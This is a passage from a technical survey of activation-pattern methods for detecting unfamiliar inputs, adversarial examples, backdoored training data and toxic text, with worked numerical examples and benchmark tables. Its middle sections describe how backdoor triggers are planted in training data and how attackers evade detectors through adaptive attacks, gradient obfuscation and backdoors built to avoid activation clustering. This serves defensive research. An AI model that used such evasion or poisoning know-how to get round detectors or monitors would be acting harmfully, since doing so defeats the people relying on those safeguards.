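where r is the density at which a state counts as fully covered.

In practice, Liu and colleagues divide the states into intervals and count the training images in each. Suppose there are 1,000 training images and 50 intervals of width 0.02. If 300 images fall in the interval containing 0.98, the density there is 300/(1,000 × 0.02) = 15. If 10 images fall in the interval containing 0.73, the density is 0.5. With r = 2.5, the coverage is 1 for the state 0.98 and 0.2 for the state 0.73. Without the cap, the state 0.98 would have a coverage of 6, which could offset the low coverage of several rare states in other neurons.

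To score an image, the detector averages coverage over all neurons in each chosen layer, then adds up these averages. A low score marks the image as out-of-distribution.

NAC averages the familiarity of individual neurons' states, so it ignores which states occur together. Suppose every training image switches on exactly one of two neurons, and each neuron is on for half the images. An image that switches on both can have full coverage, because each neuron's state is familiar on its own. A monitor that stores codes and requires an exact match would flag it.

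NAC also needs little data because it ignores combinations. With 1,000 images and 50 intervals, each interval gets 20 images on average, whereas in a large network almost every image has its own code. For the ResNets, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 training images, which is 2% of a CIFAR training set and about 0.1% of ImageNet. On both CIFAR datasets, using 1% of the training images gave results comparable to using all of them. For a vision transformer, an image classifier built from transformer layers, they used 50,000 images.

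### Coverage in software testing

Liu and colleagues took the idea of coverage from software testing. Programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because an untested line may hide a bug. In 2017, Pei and colleagues applied this to neural networks and defined neuron coverage as the proportion of neurons that a set of inputs activates. Ma and colleagues refined the measure in 2018 to account for the outputs each neuron produces on the training data.

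High neuron coverage can be a poor measure of test quality. In the three-neuron network, the input (2, 1) switches on every neuron, so one test gives 100% coverage while six of the seven linear regions remain untested. A neuron's effect also depends on which other neurons are on, so seeing it active once is weak evidence of how the network behaves in other regions.

Researchers can check directly whether NAC separates normal from unfamiliar inputs, so its use as a detector does not depend on this analogy. The analogy matters more for a second use, which is based on Liu and colleagues' hypothesis that a network generalises better when its training data cover more of each neuron's possible states. To measure this coverage, they average the coverage function over all states and all neurons. A neuron with 30 of its 50 intervals fully covered and the rest empty scores 0.6.

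They tested this on four image collections, each spanning several domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained a network on all but one domain, measured coverage every 300 steps, and compared the checkpoints' ranking by coverage with their ranking by accuracy on the remaining domain. The table gives the average rank correlation (100 means identical rankings) for coverage and for the usual criterion, accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

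| Network | Coverage | Validation accuracy | Gain in test accuracy from selecting by coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.45 | 56.52 | 0.70 points |
| ResNet-50 | 50.02 | 48.74 | 0.17 points |
| Small vision transformer | 65.67 | 62.18 | 0.54 points |
| Larger vision transformer | 41.46 | 29.85 | 1.07 points |

As Liu and colleagues claim, the correlation is positive for every network and collection, but it is not positive for every domain. For ResNet-50 on one domain it was −2.04, compared with 35.29 for validation accuracy. Liu and colleagues also chose the coverage settings by how well coverage tracked validation accuracy, so the two measures are not independent. Because the checkpoints come from the same training run, coverage and accuracy may both rise only because training continues.

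An intervention during training gives some further support. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a ResNet-18 for spreading its neurons' outputs more evenly, average accuracy on unseen domains rose from 79.01% to 79.77%. Rewarding a less even spread lowered it to 76.60%. They report this result for only one of the four collections.

### What the detector relies on

The state combines the neuron's output, the gradient of the class scores, and the deviation of the class probabilities from an even split. Liu and colleagues tested every combination of the three on ImageNet.

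| Quantities in the state | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 89.42% | 45.70% |
| Gradient | 64.13% | 84.20% |
| Deviation | 80.96% | 59.39% |
| Output and gradient | 88.90% | 43.43% |
| Output and deviation | 89.47% | 44.71% |
| Gradient and deviation | 87.85% | 49.29% |
| All three | 94.57% | 26.89% |

No pair does much better than the output alone, but all three together reduce FPR95 by almost 19 points. The deviation comes from the final prediction, so NAC's advantage depends on combining activation magnitudes with information about how the network uses them and how confident it is, and does not show that magnitudes alone are enough.

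The ablations do not test on/off bits. The closest test varies α on CIFAR-10, using only the network's last block of layers. Raising α from 100 to 1,000 lowered AUROC from 93.21% to 54.69%, close to chance. With such a steep curve, most states are near 0 or 1, which leaves little more than the sign of z ∂D/∂z. For a ReLU neuron that is on, this sign shows whether a larger output would increase or decrease D. This differs from the neuron's on/off state, so the drop in AUROC does not show that on/off codes would fail.

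Fine resolution was not necessary. The AUROC was 91.80% with 10 intervals, 93.21% with 50, and 89.69% with 1,000. With too many intervals, each contains so few training images that the counts are mostly noise.

The choice of layers mattered much more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. With only the last block, AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 58.37%. Adding the block before it raised this to 85.25%, and all four blocks gave 86.98%. On CIFAR-10, the last block alone reached 93.21%, and all four reached 94.60%.

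### Boxes around groups of patterns

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, from March 2026, combines activation patterns with magnitudes more directly. In a fully connected ReLU network, the method groups training inputs of the same class whose codes are a small Hamming distance apart. For each group, it records every neuron's lowest and highest pre-activation. These ranges form a box, and an input lies inside it if every pre-activation is within its range.

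Suppose a group in the three-neuron network contains only the points (2, 1) and (2, 0.7). Their codes are 111 and 110, and their pre-activations are (1, 2, 0.2) and (1.3, 1.7, −0.1). The box allows values from 1 to 1.3 for the first neuron, from 1.7 to 2 for the second, and from −0.1 to 0.2 for the third. In the plane, the accepted inputs form a small tilted square with the two points at opposite corners.

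The point (20, 10) has the same code as (2, 1), but its pre-activations are 10, 29 and 9.2, all outside the box. The method can score the point by counting the values outside their ranges, which gives 3, or by adding up their distances from those ranges, which gives 8.7 + 27 + 9 = 44.7. An input's final score is the lowest score it gets from any box of its predicted class.

A box covers several codes only if some of its ranges include both positive and negative values. A box with n such ranges can cover at most 2ⁿ codes. In the example, only the third range includes both, so the box covers 111 and 110. Grouping by Hamming distance keeps n small. However, if two neurons vary within a group and the training codes are 10 and 01, the box may also accept 11 and 00. Like NAC, the box checks each neuron separately, but only within a group of similar inputs.

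The paper also proves that flipping one bit changes the matrix of the network's affine map by a rank-one matrix, so the change acts along a single direction. It describes such differences as subtle, but they can be arbitrarily large, as Sharkey acknowledged.

For convolutional networks, the method instead records three values per channel: the share of positions where the channel is on, its lowest pre-activation and its highest. It also uses the outputs of the last hidden layer. It separately rescales the vectors of lowest values, highest values and last-layer outputs to length 1, so the boxes capture relative rather than absolute magnitudes, and tripling all of a layer's pre-activations would not change the score.

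Another variant calculates the score for every class and averages the scores, weighting each by the network's probability for that class. Suppose an image scores 5 for one class and 40 for another. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 5.35, but with 0.6 and 0.4 it is 19. An uncertain prediction can therefore raise the score. On ImageNet, this weighting improved AUROC by about three to four points.

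### Results on shared benchmarks

*OpenOOD* (2022) provides common datasets for comparing detectors and divides the tests into near and far. In near tests, the images contain new classes but otherwise resemble the training data, as when a network trained on CIFAR-10 receives images from CIFAR-100. In far tests, the style of the images also changes, as with handwritten digits or close-ups of textures. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extends the comparison to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet.

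The NAC and box-method papers use the same benchmark networks and give the same figures for older detectors, so their results are comparable, although neither paper compares them. The next table shows AUROC followed by FPR95, using ResNets and the probability-weighted box distance. The nearest-neighbour detector measures distances between real-valued features.

| Training data and test | Highest class probability | Nearest neighbour | NAC | Boxes |
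|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73% / 31.72% | 92.96% / 24.27% | 94.60% / 18.31% | 95.08% / 18.02% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.76% / 58.70% | 82.40% / 53.65% | 86.98% / 40.14% | 87.55% / 43.45% |
| ImageNet, far | 85.23% / 51.45% | 90.18% / 34.13% | 95.29% / 22.49% | 95.13% / 22.68% |
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03% / 48.17% | 90.64% / 34.01% | 90.88% / 30.80% | 90.76% / 34.03% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27% / 54.80% | 80.18% / 61.22% | not reported | 80.26% / 57.26% |
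| ImageNet, near | 76.02% / 65.68% | 71.10% / 70.87% | not reported | 77.90% / 68.03% |

Both methods clearly outperform the simpler detectors in the far tests, but most of this lead disappears in the near tests. On CIFAR-100, the boxes do no better than the network's highest class probability, which requires no access to its neurons. On ImageNet, they have a slightly higher AUROC but accept more than two thirds of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold.

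The claim that NAC gets the best results on ImageNet depends on averaging scores over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. ASH, which modifies activations as the network runs, scored 95.74% in the far tests on the ResNet-50 alone but was close to chance on the transformer. SCALE, a later method that builds on ASH, reached 96.53% in the far tests and 81.36% in the near tests on the ResNet-50, ahead of the boxes in both. The boxes did best on transformers, with AUROCs of 81.20% and 82.33% in the near tests, compared with 80.09% and 78.97% for the best older detectors.

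The methods also differed in their use of validation data. Liu and colleagues chose the number of intervals, the coverage threshold and α for each layer using validation images, some of which were out-of-distribution. For the CIFAR networks, the out-of-distribution images came from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies half of the near tests for CIFAR-10. In these tests, NAC led the nearest-neighbour detector by 0.42 points on Tiny ImageNet and 0.05 on CIFAR-100. The box method did not use the benchmark's validation data for tuning.

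### Signs and magnitudes on the same network

The box paper directly compares signs with magnitudes. The share of positions where a channel is on depends only on the signs of its pre-activations, while its lowest and highest values depend on their magnitudes. None of the three depends on where in the image the channel responds. The table gives AUROC for boxes built from each kind of value, with the same networks and the same grouping of training images.

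| Values in the box | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positions on | 95.83% | 90.15% | 87.18% | 72.06% |
| Lowest pre-activation | 94.27% | 90.54% | 86.44% | 77.92% |
| Highest pre-activation | 93.29% | 89.72% | 87.50% | 75.83% |
| Last hidden layer | 92.52% | 90.04% | 83.48% | 79.62% |
| All combined | 94.47% | 90.67% | 88.03% | 77.45% |

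Signs were enough in three of the four tests. On CIFAR-10, they gave the best result in the far test, and the differences in the near test were about as large as the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, they came within a point of the best single kind of value in the far test, but in the near test they were 3.8 to 5.9 points behind the lowest and highest values and 7.6 behind the last hidden layer. Magnitudes therefore seem to matter most when a network has learned many classes and the unfamiliar images look like its training data.

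The share of active positions is a graded number, although it is computed from bits. A channel that is on at 10 of 64 positions has a different share from one that is on at 50, but a code with one bit per channel could record both as on. The comparison therefore does not show how well one-bit codes would perform. Olber and colleagues tested such codes, but with different networks and datasets, so their AUROCs cannot be compared with those of NAC or the boxes.

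### Unfamiliar in what way

A detector's high average score can hide weak results on some kinds of abnormal input. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, NAC reached AUROCs of 93.15% on handwritten digits, 92.40% on house numbers and 89.32% on textures. On photographs of places it reached only 73.05%, below the 79.22% achieved by using the network's highest class probability as the score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network's neurons behave less stably because its accuracy on CIFAR-100 is only about 77%.

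The layer results suggest another explanation. Liu and colleagues note that early layers tend to reflect an image's style and later layers its content. On CIFAR-100, NAC barely worked with the last block alone and needed earlier ones, so it may mostly have detected unfamiliar styles. The boxes show a similar trade-off. Switching from the last hidden layer alone to the version with the most convolutional layers raised far AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 83.48% to 89.91% but lowered near AUROC from 79.62% to 76.21%.

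Style and content can also change independently. A sketch of a dog shows a familiar class in an unfamiliar style, while a photograph of an unknown animal shows an unfamiliar class in a familiar style. If a detector gives both the same score, a user cannot tell from it whether the network's answer might still be right. *OpenOOD v1.5* addresses this with full-spectrum tests, which examine detection together with the ability to handle familiar classes under changed conditions. The two papers report no results on these tests for NAC or the boxes.

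Identifying what is unfamiliar would require more than a score. NAC averages over thousands of neurons, so a new animal and a strange texture can receive the same score. The boxes keep more information because each out-of-range value belongs to a particular channel and layer. Researchers could check whether new animals and new textures push different channels out of range, but they would still need labelled examples to learn what each combination of channels means.

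## Detecting adversarial and backdoored inputs

An attacker designs an input to fool the network, whereas an unfamiliar animal or texture differs from the training data by accident. An attacker who knows about a detector can design the same input to fool both the network and the detector.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) requires an adversarial example to be close to a natural input, as measured by Euclidean distance, the largest change to any pixel, or the number of changed pixels.

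Unlike an adversarial input, a backdoor requires access to the training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a backdoor that makes a network assign inputs from a source class to a target class when they contain a trigger. The network classifies inputs without the trigger as if there were no backdoor. For example, an attacker can add pictures of stop signs with a sticker to the training data and label them as speed limit signs. The trained network then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but mistakes stop signs with the sticker for speed limit signs.

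### Why an attack might leave a trace

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, hypothesise that adversarial examples work by producing patterns in late ReLU layers that natural images do not. They suggest that a neuron can have large outputs in parts of the input space with almost no training data, because training does not correct its outputs there.

Suppose three neurons receive a single input x and have pre-activations x + 1, x and x − 1. The sum relu(x + 1) − 2 relu(x) + relu(x − 1) peaks at 1 when x = 0 and is zero at or beyond −1 and 1. If every training input is below −1 or above 1, the only codes seen in training are 000 (all neurons off) and 111 (all on), and the bump in the middle has no effect on training. Moving an input from 1.1 to 0.1 raises the sum from 0 to 0.9 and changes the code from 111 to 110, which no training input has. A network can therefore contain regions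 where the output changes and the code is new, but Lu and colleagues do not show that real attacks rely on them.

Chen and colleagues argue that a backdoored network gives clean and triggered inputs the same label for different reasons. It classifies a real speed-limit sign correctly because it detects features of speed-limit signs, but it classifies a stop sign with the trigger sticker as a speed-limit sign because it detects features of stop signs together with the sticker. They expect this difference to appear in the activations.

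In large networks, almost every natural image has its own on/off code, so a new code is not enough to identify an attack. A detector can work only if attacked inputs differ from natural ones in some consistent way.

### SafetyNet

SafetyNet applies one or three thresholds to each neuron in a late ReLU layer, giving a binary or four-level code. With one threshold at zero, this would be the activation pattern. A support vector machine (SVM) then classifies the code c as natural or adversarial by the sign of

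f(c) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−|c − cᵢ|²/2σ²) + b.

Here cᵢ is a stored training code, yᵢ is 1 if that code came from an adversarial image and −1 if it came from a natural one, αᵢ is a learned weight, b is a constant, and σ sets how quickly a stored code's influence fades with distance. For binary codes, |c − cᵢ|² is the Hamming distance. If σ² is 5, a stored code has 37% of its full influence at a distance of 10 bits and less than 1% at 50.

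This detector learns from examples of attacks, unlike a monitor that stores only normal patterns. Lu and colleagues tested it on a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet, using four kinds of attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount in one step. Two iterative methods take many smaller steps; one limits the Euclidean distance from the original image, and the other limits the largest change to any pixel. DeepFool looks for a small change that moves the image just across the nearest class boundary.

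When training and testing used the same attack, SafetyNet performed about as well as a detector by Metzen and colleagues (2017), a small neural network that takes real-valued activations as input. Discarding most of the magnitude information therefore did little to reduce performance in this test. When both detectors were trained on one iterative attack and tested on the others, SafetyNet kept more of its accuracy. Lu and colleagues suggest that coarse codes hide irrelevant details that a detector might otherwise learn. However, the two detectors use different classifiers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the codes.

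DeepFool attacks were harder to detect, especially with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Images that the network misclassified with lower confidence tended to have codes that were less abnormal, so SafetyNet also rejects an image if the ratio of its second-highest class probability to its highest is too large. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 0.25, so SafetyNet rejects an image with top probabilities of 60% and 20%, a ratio of 0.33. This check rejected 7.22% of unattacked images on CIFAR-10 and 10.98% on ImageNet, where the limit was 0.5.

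### Voting with selected bits

Jamil and colleagues used the on/off states directly, representing each image as a vector of about 6.3 million bits from the 17 ReLU layers of ResNet-50. They compared the vectors of 50,000 ImageNet photographs with those of FGSM versions of the same photographs, and looked for neurons that were usually on for one group and off for the other.

No neuron separated the groups perfectly. The largest differences were about 60 percentage points, for example when a neuron is on for 80% of the originals and 20% of the attacked images. The method keeps a bit if at least a share λ of the originals have one value and at least a share λ of the attacked images have the other. The detector accepts a new image if at least half of its selected bits have the value typical of originals, and otherwise reports an attack.

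With λ = 0.77, only five bits remained, all from the ninth and tenth layers, but they were enough to classify 83% of the validation images correctly. Lowering λ to 0.51 added many weaker bits and raised accuracy to 91.14%. Jamil and colleagues chose 0.54, which needed far fewer bits than 0.51 for almost the same accuracy, and reached 89.84% on the test images. They repeated the procedure with DAmageNet, a published set of adversarial images made by a different attack, and reached 90.81% accuracy.

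These accuracies are for equal numbers of original and attacked images. On the FGSM validation set, the detector caught 96.0% of attacks but also flagged 14.1% of originals. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, about 141 of every 142 warnings would be false alarms.

### An attack or just an unfamiliar image

Jamil and colleagues plan to examine whether the method detects adversarial images specifically or any out-of-distribution image. Their experiments can't answer this because every test image was either an original or an attacked copy. A useful control would be copies with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. If the detector also flagged those, it would be responding to altered pixels rather than to whatever causes the misclassification.

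They used attacked versions of all 50,000 photographs, whether or not the attack had changed the predicted class. The detector may therefore recognise FGSM's changes even where the attack failed. They also selected separate bits for FGSM and DAmageNet and did not test either set of bits on the other attack.

Lu and colleagues give more direct evidence that SafetyNet reacts to unfamiliar images even without an attack. They trained a VGG-19 to judge whether a colour image and a depth map came from the same real scene, and attached a SafetyNet detector to each of two layers. At least one detector flagged 12.7% of pairs from ordinary real scenes, 82.2% of pairs that had only been heavily compressed, and 57.2% of pairs from a computer-animated film, though there were only 54 film pairs. Lu and colleagues consider this desirable because the classifier is unreliable on unfamiliar images, but it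 means that a warning does not show that the input was attacked.

SafetyNet also flagged 83.3% of attacked pairs from real scenes, though the classifier still labelled 15.3% of these pairs correctly. Lu and colleagues note that attacks tend to distort activation patterns even when the label does not change. An unusual pattern can therefore be a side effect of altering the image rather than the cause of a wrong answer.

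### When the attacker knows about the detector

The attacks tested so far aimed only to fool the classifier. Lu and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to fool SafetyNet as well, because the thresholds make finding a suitable input a hard discrete problem. A small change to the image usually leaves the code the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow from the detector. A small σ has a similar effect, since the SVM's score barely changes unless a code is close to a stored one.

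They also sketch a proof that imitating a given code is intractable. The inputs that give one deep neuron a chosen bit can form several separate regions, so the search problem is not convex. But gradient methods routinely solve the non-convex problems in ordinary adversarial attacks, so non-convexity does not always make a problem hard in practice. The attacker also does not have to reproduce a particular code, since any code that the SVM accepts will do.

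Lu and colleagues tested the four-level version against attacks that targeted the classifier and detector together. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that were misclassified and undetected, with and without the confidence check. The L0 attack limits the number of changed pixels, and the L2 attack limits the Euclidean distance from the original image.

| Dataset and attack | SafetyNet's SVM | SVM with confidence check | Metzen's detector | Metzen's detector with confidence check |
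|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 19.73% | 9.86% | 20.73% | 19.69% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 18.70% | 7.32% | 12.30% | 11.57% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 6.86% | 3.41% | 1.89% | 1.19% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 22.01% | 8.32% | 96.24% | 35.39% |
| ImageNet, L0 | 25.15% | 23.19% | 70.52% | 52.56% |
| ImageNet, L2 | 26.40% | 15.05% | 36.43% | 26.66% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 12.97% | 8.26% | 21.25% | 12.16% |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 45.26% | 2.32% | 100.00% | 4.49% |

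SafetyNet's SVM did better than Metzen's detector on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it had a clear advantage only against DeepFool. Much of the protection came from the confidence check, which uses the class probabilities rather than the codes. On ImageNet, this check reduced DeepFool's success rate from 45.26% to 2.32% against SafetyNet and from 100% to 4.49% against Metzen's detector.

Some of the low rates reflect weak attacks. In the L2 test on CIFAR-10, the classifier still labeled about 70% of the attacked images correctly, and SafetyNet's SVM failed to detect 63% of the rest. For the same attack on ImageNet, the classifier mislabeled about 95% of the images, and the SVM failed to detect 28% of those.

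Carlini and Wagner's results for Metzen's detector show how much the choice of attack matters. On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack by Lu and colleagues succeeded against the detector on only 12.30% of images. Carlini and Wagner report that their attack defeated it completely, with changes invisible to people. Even when they didn't try to evade the detector, it caught only 81% of their stronger attacks, compared with 99% of simple ones, and raised false alarms on 28% of natural images.

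Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them when the attacker knew how the detector worked. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. SafetyNet was not one of the ten, but another detector in the study uses the same kind of exponential weighting. It compares an image's real-valued activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, this detector rated 80% of adversarial images as more normal than the originals. On MNIST, the average Euclidean change needed for a successful attack rose from 2.05 without a detector to 3.81 with this one, and people could begin to notice the larger changes.

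Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examine whether hiding gradients stops attackers. They found that seven of nine defences from one machine-learning conference relied on making gradients absent, incorrect or hard to use. Their attacks overcame six of the seven completely and the other partly. Lu and colleagues describe their own defence, SafetyNet, as a form of gradient obfuscation.

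One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, also uses thresholds, but it applies them to pixels rather than neurons. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. An earlier attack left the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 50%, but the attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% with pixel changes of the same maximum size. The thresholds had made the gradient useless to the earlier attack without making the network harder to fool.

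*Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) tested its own version of SafetyNet on MNIST because the original code was unavailable. This version used four-level codes and the confidence check, and its SVM detected attacks with 95.15% accuracy. An attacker who could see the system's outputs, but not its internal values, evaded the system on 98 of 100 images. This is strong evidence against the claim that discrete codes are inherently hard to imitate, but the test did not measure the attack's success rate against the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

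### Clustering the activations of poisoned data

Activation clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, searches the training data for backdoor examples using real-valued activations rather than on/off bits. After training the network on the untrusted data, it records each example's activations in the last hidden layer. It then groups the examples by label, reduces each activation vector to ten numbers, and uses k-means to split each label's examples into two clusters.

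When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images in each MNIST class, activation clustering separated poisoned from legitimate images with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure on raw pixels reached 58.6%, which is worse than calling every image legitimate. With 33% of each class poisoned, it reached 90.8% on raw pixels, so the advantage of using activations depends partly on how common the poisoned images are. Activation clustering also reached 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews with a nonsense word as the trigger.

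K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the method also needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters are separated, was at least 0.13 in most poisoned classes and at most 0.11 in clean ones. But one class of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poisoned images.

A more reliable test is to remove one cluster, train a new network on the remaining data, and use that network to classify the removed examples. In one MNIST test, the new network assigned 90% of the removed poisoned images to their source class and only 1% to the attacker's label. When the removed cluster was legitimate, the new network gave 96% of its images their original label. This test requires another training run, but it checks how the suspicious images affect the network rather than how unusual they look.

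Chen and colleagues also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering still separated the poisoned images with 99.9% accuracy. In a plot, the poisoned images lay close to legitimate 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less clearly separated from each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to distinguish the source classes from the target class, but that training did not require it to distinguish digits with the same label. If so, the clusters mainly reflect classes the network learned from its labels, rather than anything specific to backdoors.

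Another approach is to find neurons that only the trigger switches on. Chen and colleagues describe fine-pruning, a 2018 defence that removes neurons, starting with those dormant on clean data, until accuracy on a trusted dataset has fallen by a set amount. It then retrains the network slightly. Dormancy is closer to the on/off state than the values used in activation clustering are. Removing a neuron that is off for every clean input does not change the outputs for those inputs, but may disable a backdoor that depends on it. However, a backdoor can also use neurons that ordinary inputs switch on, and removing those lowers accuracy. Activation clustering needs no trusted data and keeps the network's accuracy on normal inputs.

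Neither method tests whether on/off patterns alone would reveal a backdoor. Researchers could test this for activation clustering by replacing the last layer's activations with on/off values and repeating the experiment on the same poisoned data.

### Backdoors that resemble normal data

In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who could change only the training data to evade their detection method, although they called for further work. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) described a way in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. They confirmed that poisoned and clean examples have separable activations for a range of existing backdoors. They then designed backdoors to suppress this separation, and detectors that relied on it performed poorly.

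Poisoned and clean examples can be hard to separate even when the backdoor was not designed to evade detection. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the two do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examines networks that nobody has poisoned and finds that some patterns still act as triggers. Under activation clustering, the silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets that included triggered images, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores. A threshold low enough to catch the triggered sets would therefore also flag many clean ones. These networks had no poisoned training examples to represent differently from clean ones.

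### Signatures and necessary properties

One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested looks for unusual values in an image's last principal components, the directions in which the training images vary least. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of handwritten digits are almost always zero, while typical attacks change them slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could evade the detector on MNIST by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

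An unusual activation pattern may be a signature in the same sense. An adversarial example has to make the wrong class score highest. Normal members of that class do this too, so a wrong answer does not require an unusual pattern. Ordinary errors confirm this, since Cheng and colleagues' monitor missed misclassified digits whose codes matched those of correctly classified training images. Carlini and Wagner concluded from their ten cases that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from natural images.

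A signature detector can still be useful against attackers who do not know about it, and evading it may require larger changes to the input. But its accuracy on one set of attacks is weak evidence of its accuracy on others. For example, Zhao and colleagues' path-based detector did much worse on one attack when its path search had used only a simpler attack.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that backdoor detection is not well defined without assumptions about the data or the attack. Activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples look different inside the network. Other defences make assumptions about how the backdoor affects the network's behaviour. These assumptions need not depend on the kind of trigger or how the network represents it, and they are closer to a property that every backdoor must have, since a trigger that never changes the answer is not a backdoor. But an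 activation pattern records a single run of the network, so testing for that effect requires comparing the run with one without the trigger, or with one from a network trained without the poisoned data.

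## Detecting toxic text from gate signs in language models

An image has one activation pattern per layer, but a text in a language model has one per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a 500-token text has 500 patterns in each layer. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Solves Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) reduces all the patterns in a layer to seven numbers and uses these numbers to detect toxic text. The best detector reached an AUROC of 99.18%, but much of this performance could come from differences between the sources of the toxic and harmless texts.

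### Gates that never close completely

Balestriero and colleagues worked mainly with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models with about seven billion weights each. Every layer of these models contains a gated MLP, which processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector x by two weight matrices. For each gate k, the first matrix gives the gate's pre-activation hₖ and the second gives another number, uₖ. The MLP then computes

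silu(hₖ) × uₖ, where silu(h) = h/(1 + e⁻ʰ),

and a third matrix combines these products into the MLP's output.

The function silu is a smooth version of ReLU that turns 3 into 2.86 and −3 into −0.14. A gate with a negative pre-activation therefore still outputs a small negative value, whereas a ReLU neuron that is off outputs exactly zero.

The gate sign is 1 if hₖ is positive and 0 otherwise. It carries less information than a ReLU neuron's bit because the product also depends on uₖ. When hₖ is 3, a uₖ of 2 gives a product of 5.7 and a uₖ of −2 gives −5.7. The gate sign is 1 in both cases, but the two products push the MLP's output in opposite directions.

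The MLPs in these models have no biases, so every gate's boundary passes through the origin, and scaling a token's vector by a positive number never changes its gate signs.

### Seven numbers per layer

For each token, the published code starts by measuring the share of gates with a positive pre-activation and the distance from the token's vector to the nearest gate boundary. The distance to a gate's boundary is |h| divided by the length of the gate's weight vector, where h is the gate's pre-activation.

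An example MLP has three gates with weight vectors (1, 0), (3, −4) and (0, 2), which have lengths 1, 5 and 2. The input text has two tokens, A and B.

| Token | Vector | Pre-activations | Gate signs | Share positive | Distances | Nearest boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2, 2, 2 | 111 | 1 | 2, 0.4, 1 | 0.4 |
| B | (−1, 2) | −1, −11, 4 | 001 | 0.333 | 1, 2.2, 2 | 1 |

The first four features are the mean (0.667), minimum (0.333), maximum (1) and standard deviation (0.471) of the shares over all tokens. The other three are the minimum (0.4), mean (0.7) and standard deviation (0.424) of the distances to the nearest boundary. The code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by the number of tokens minus one.

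In the printed code, the line for the third feature mistakenly computes the minimum share again instead of the maximum, which is what the formulas in the text give. If the experiments used the code as printed, each layer had only six different features.

Llama2-7B has 32 layers, which gives 224 features for a text of any length. Each layer has 11,008 gates, so a full record would contain 352,256 signs per token.

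### Counts without identities

The first four features depend on how many gates are positive, not on which ones. Suppose we replace token B with the vector (−1, −2). Its pre-activations are −1, 5 and −4, so its gate signs are 010 instead of 001. One gate in three is still positive, and the nearest boundary is still 1 away. All seven features stay the same, although the token is now on the other side of two boundaries.

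The features therefore do not identify a region. A layer with 11,008 gates has more than 10^3000 sign patterns in which exactly half the gates are positive, and all of them give the same share of positive gates. The features also discard the order of the tokens, since means, minimums, maximums and standard deviations do not depend on it.

A token's distance to the nearest gate boundary carries little information about the other gates. If its distances to all 11,008 boundaries were independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, ignoring the sign, the smallest would average about 0.0001 and would depend only on a single gate that happened to be close to zero.

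### The claim of exactness

Balestriero and colleagues describe the MLP as a continuous piecewise affine map, with one affine map per region, and say this description is exact. It holds for an ordinary ReLU network but not for a gated MLP.

The multiplication by uₖ already breaks it. Suppose we replace silu with ReLU, so that the gates switch off completely. Let the first gate in the example have a second weight vector of (1, 1), so that u₁ = x1 + x2. Where this gate is on, its product is

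x1 × (x1 + x2) = x1² + x1x2,

which is quadratic. It equals 6 at (2, 1) and 24 at (4, 2), and both points have gate signs 111. An affine map would give the average of these values, 15, at the midpoint (3, 1.5), but the product there is 13.5. Even with ReLU gates, the MLP would be piecewise quadratic.

With silu, the formula no longer changes at the boundaries. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while silu's slope is 0.5 there and changes smoothly on both sides. Balestriero and colleagues answer that silu corresponds to a ReLU that chooses its region probabilistically. This is true in the sense that silu(h) is the average output of a random switch that passes h with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). But token A then does not belong to a single region. Each of its three switches is on with probability 0.88, so it has pattern 111 with probability only 0.68. These probabilities change with the token's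 vector, so the average is not affine either.

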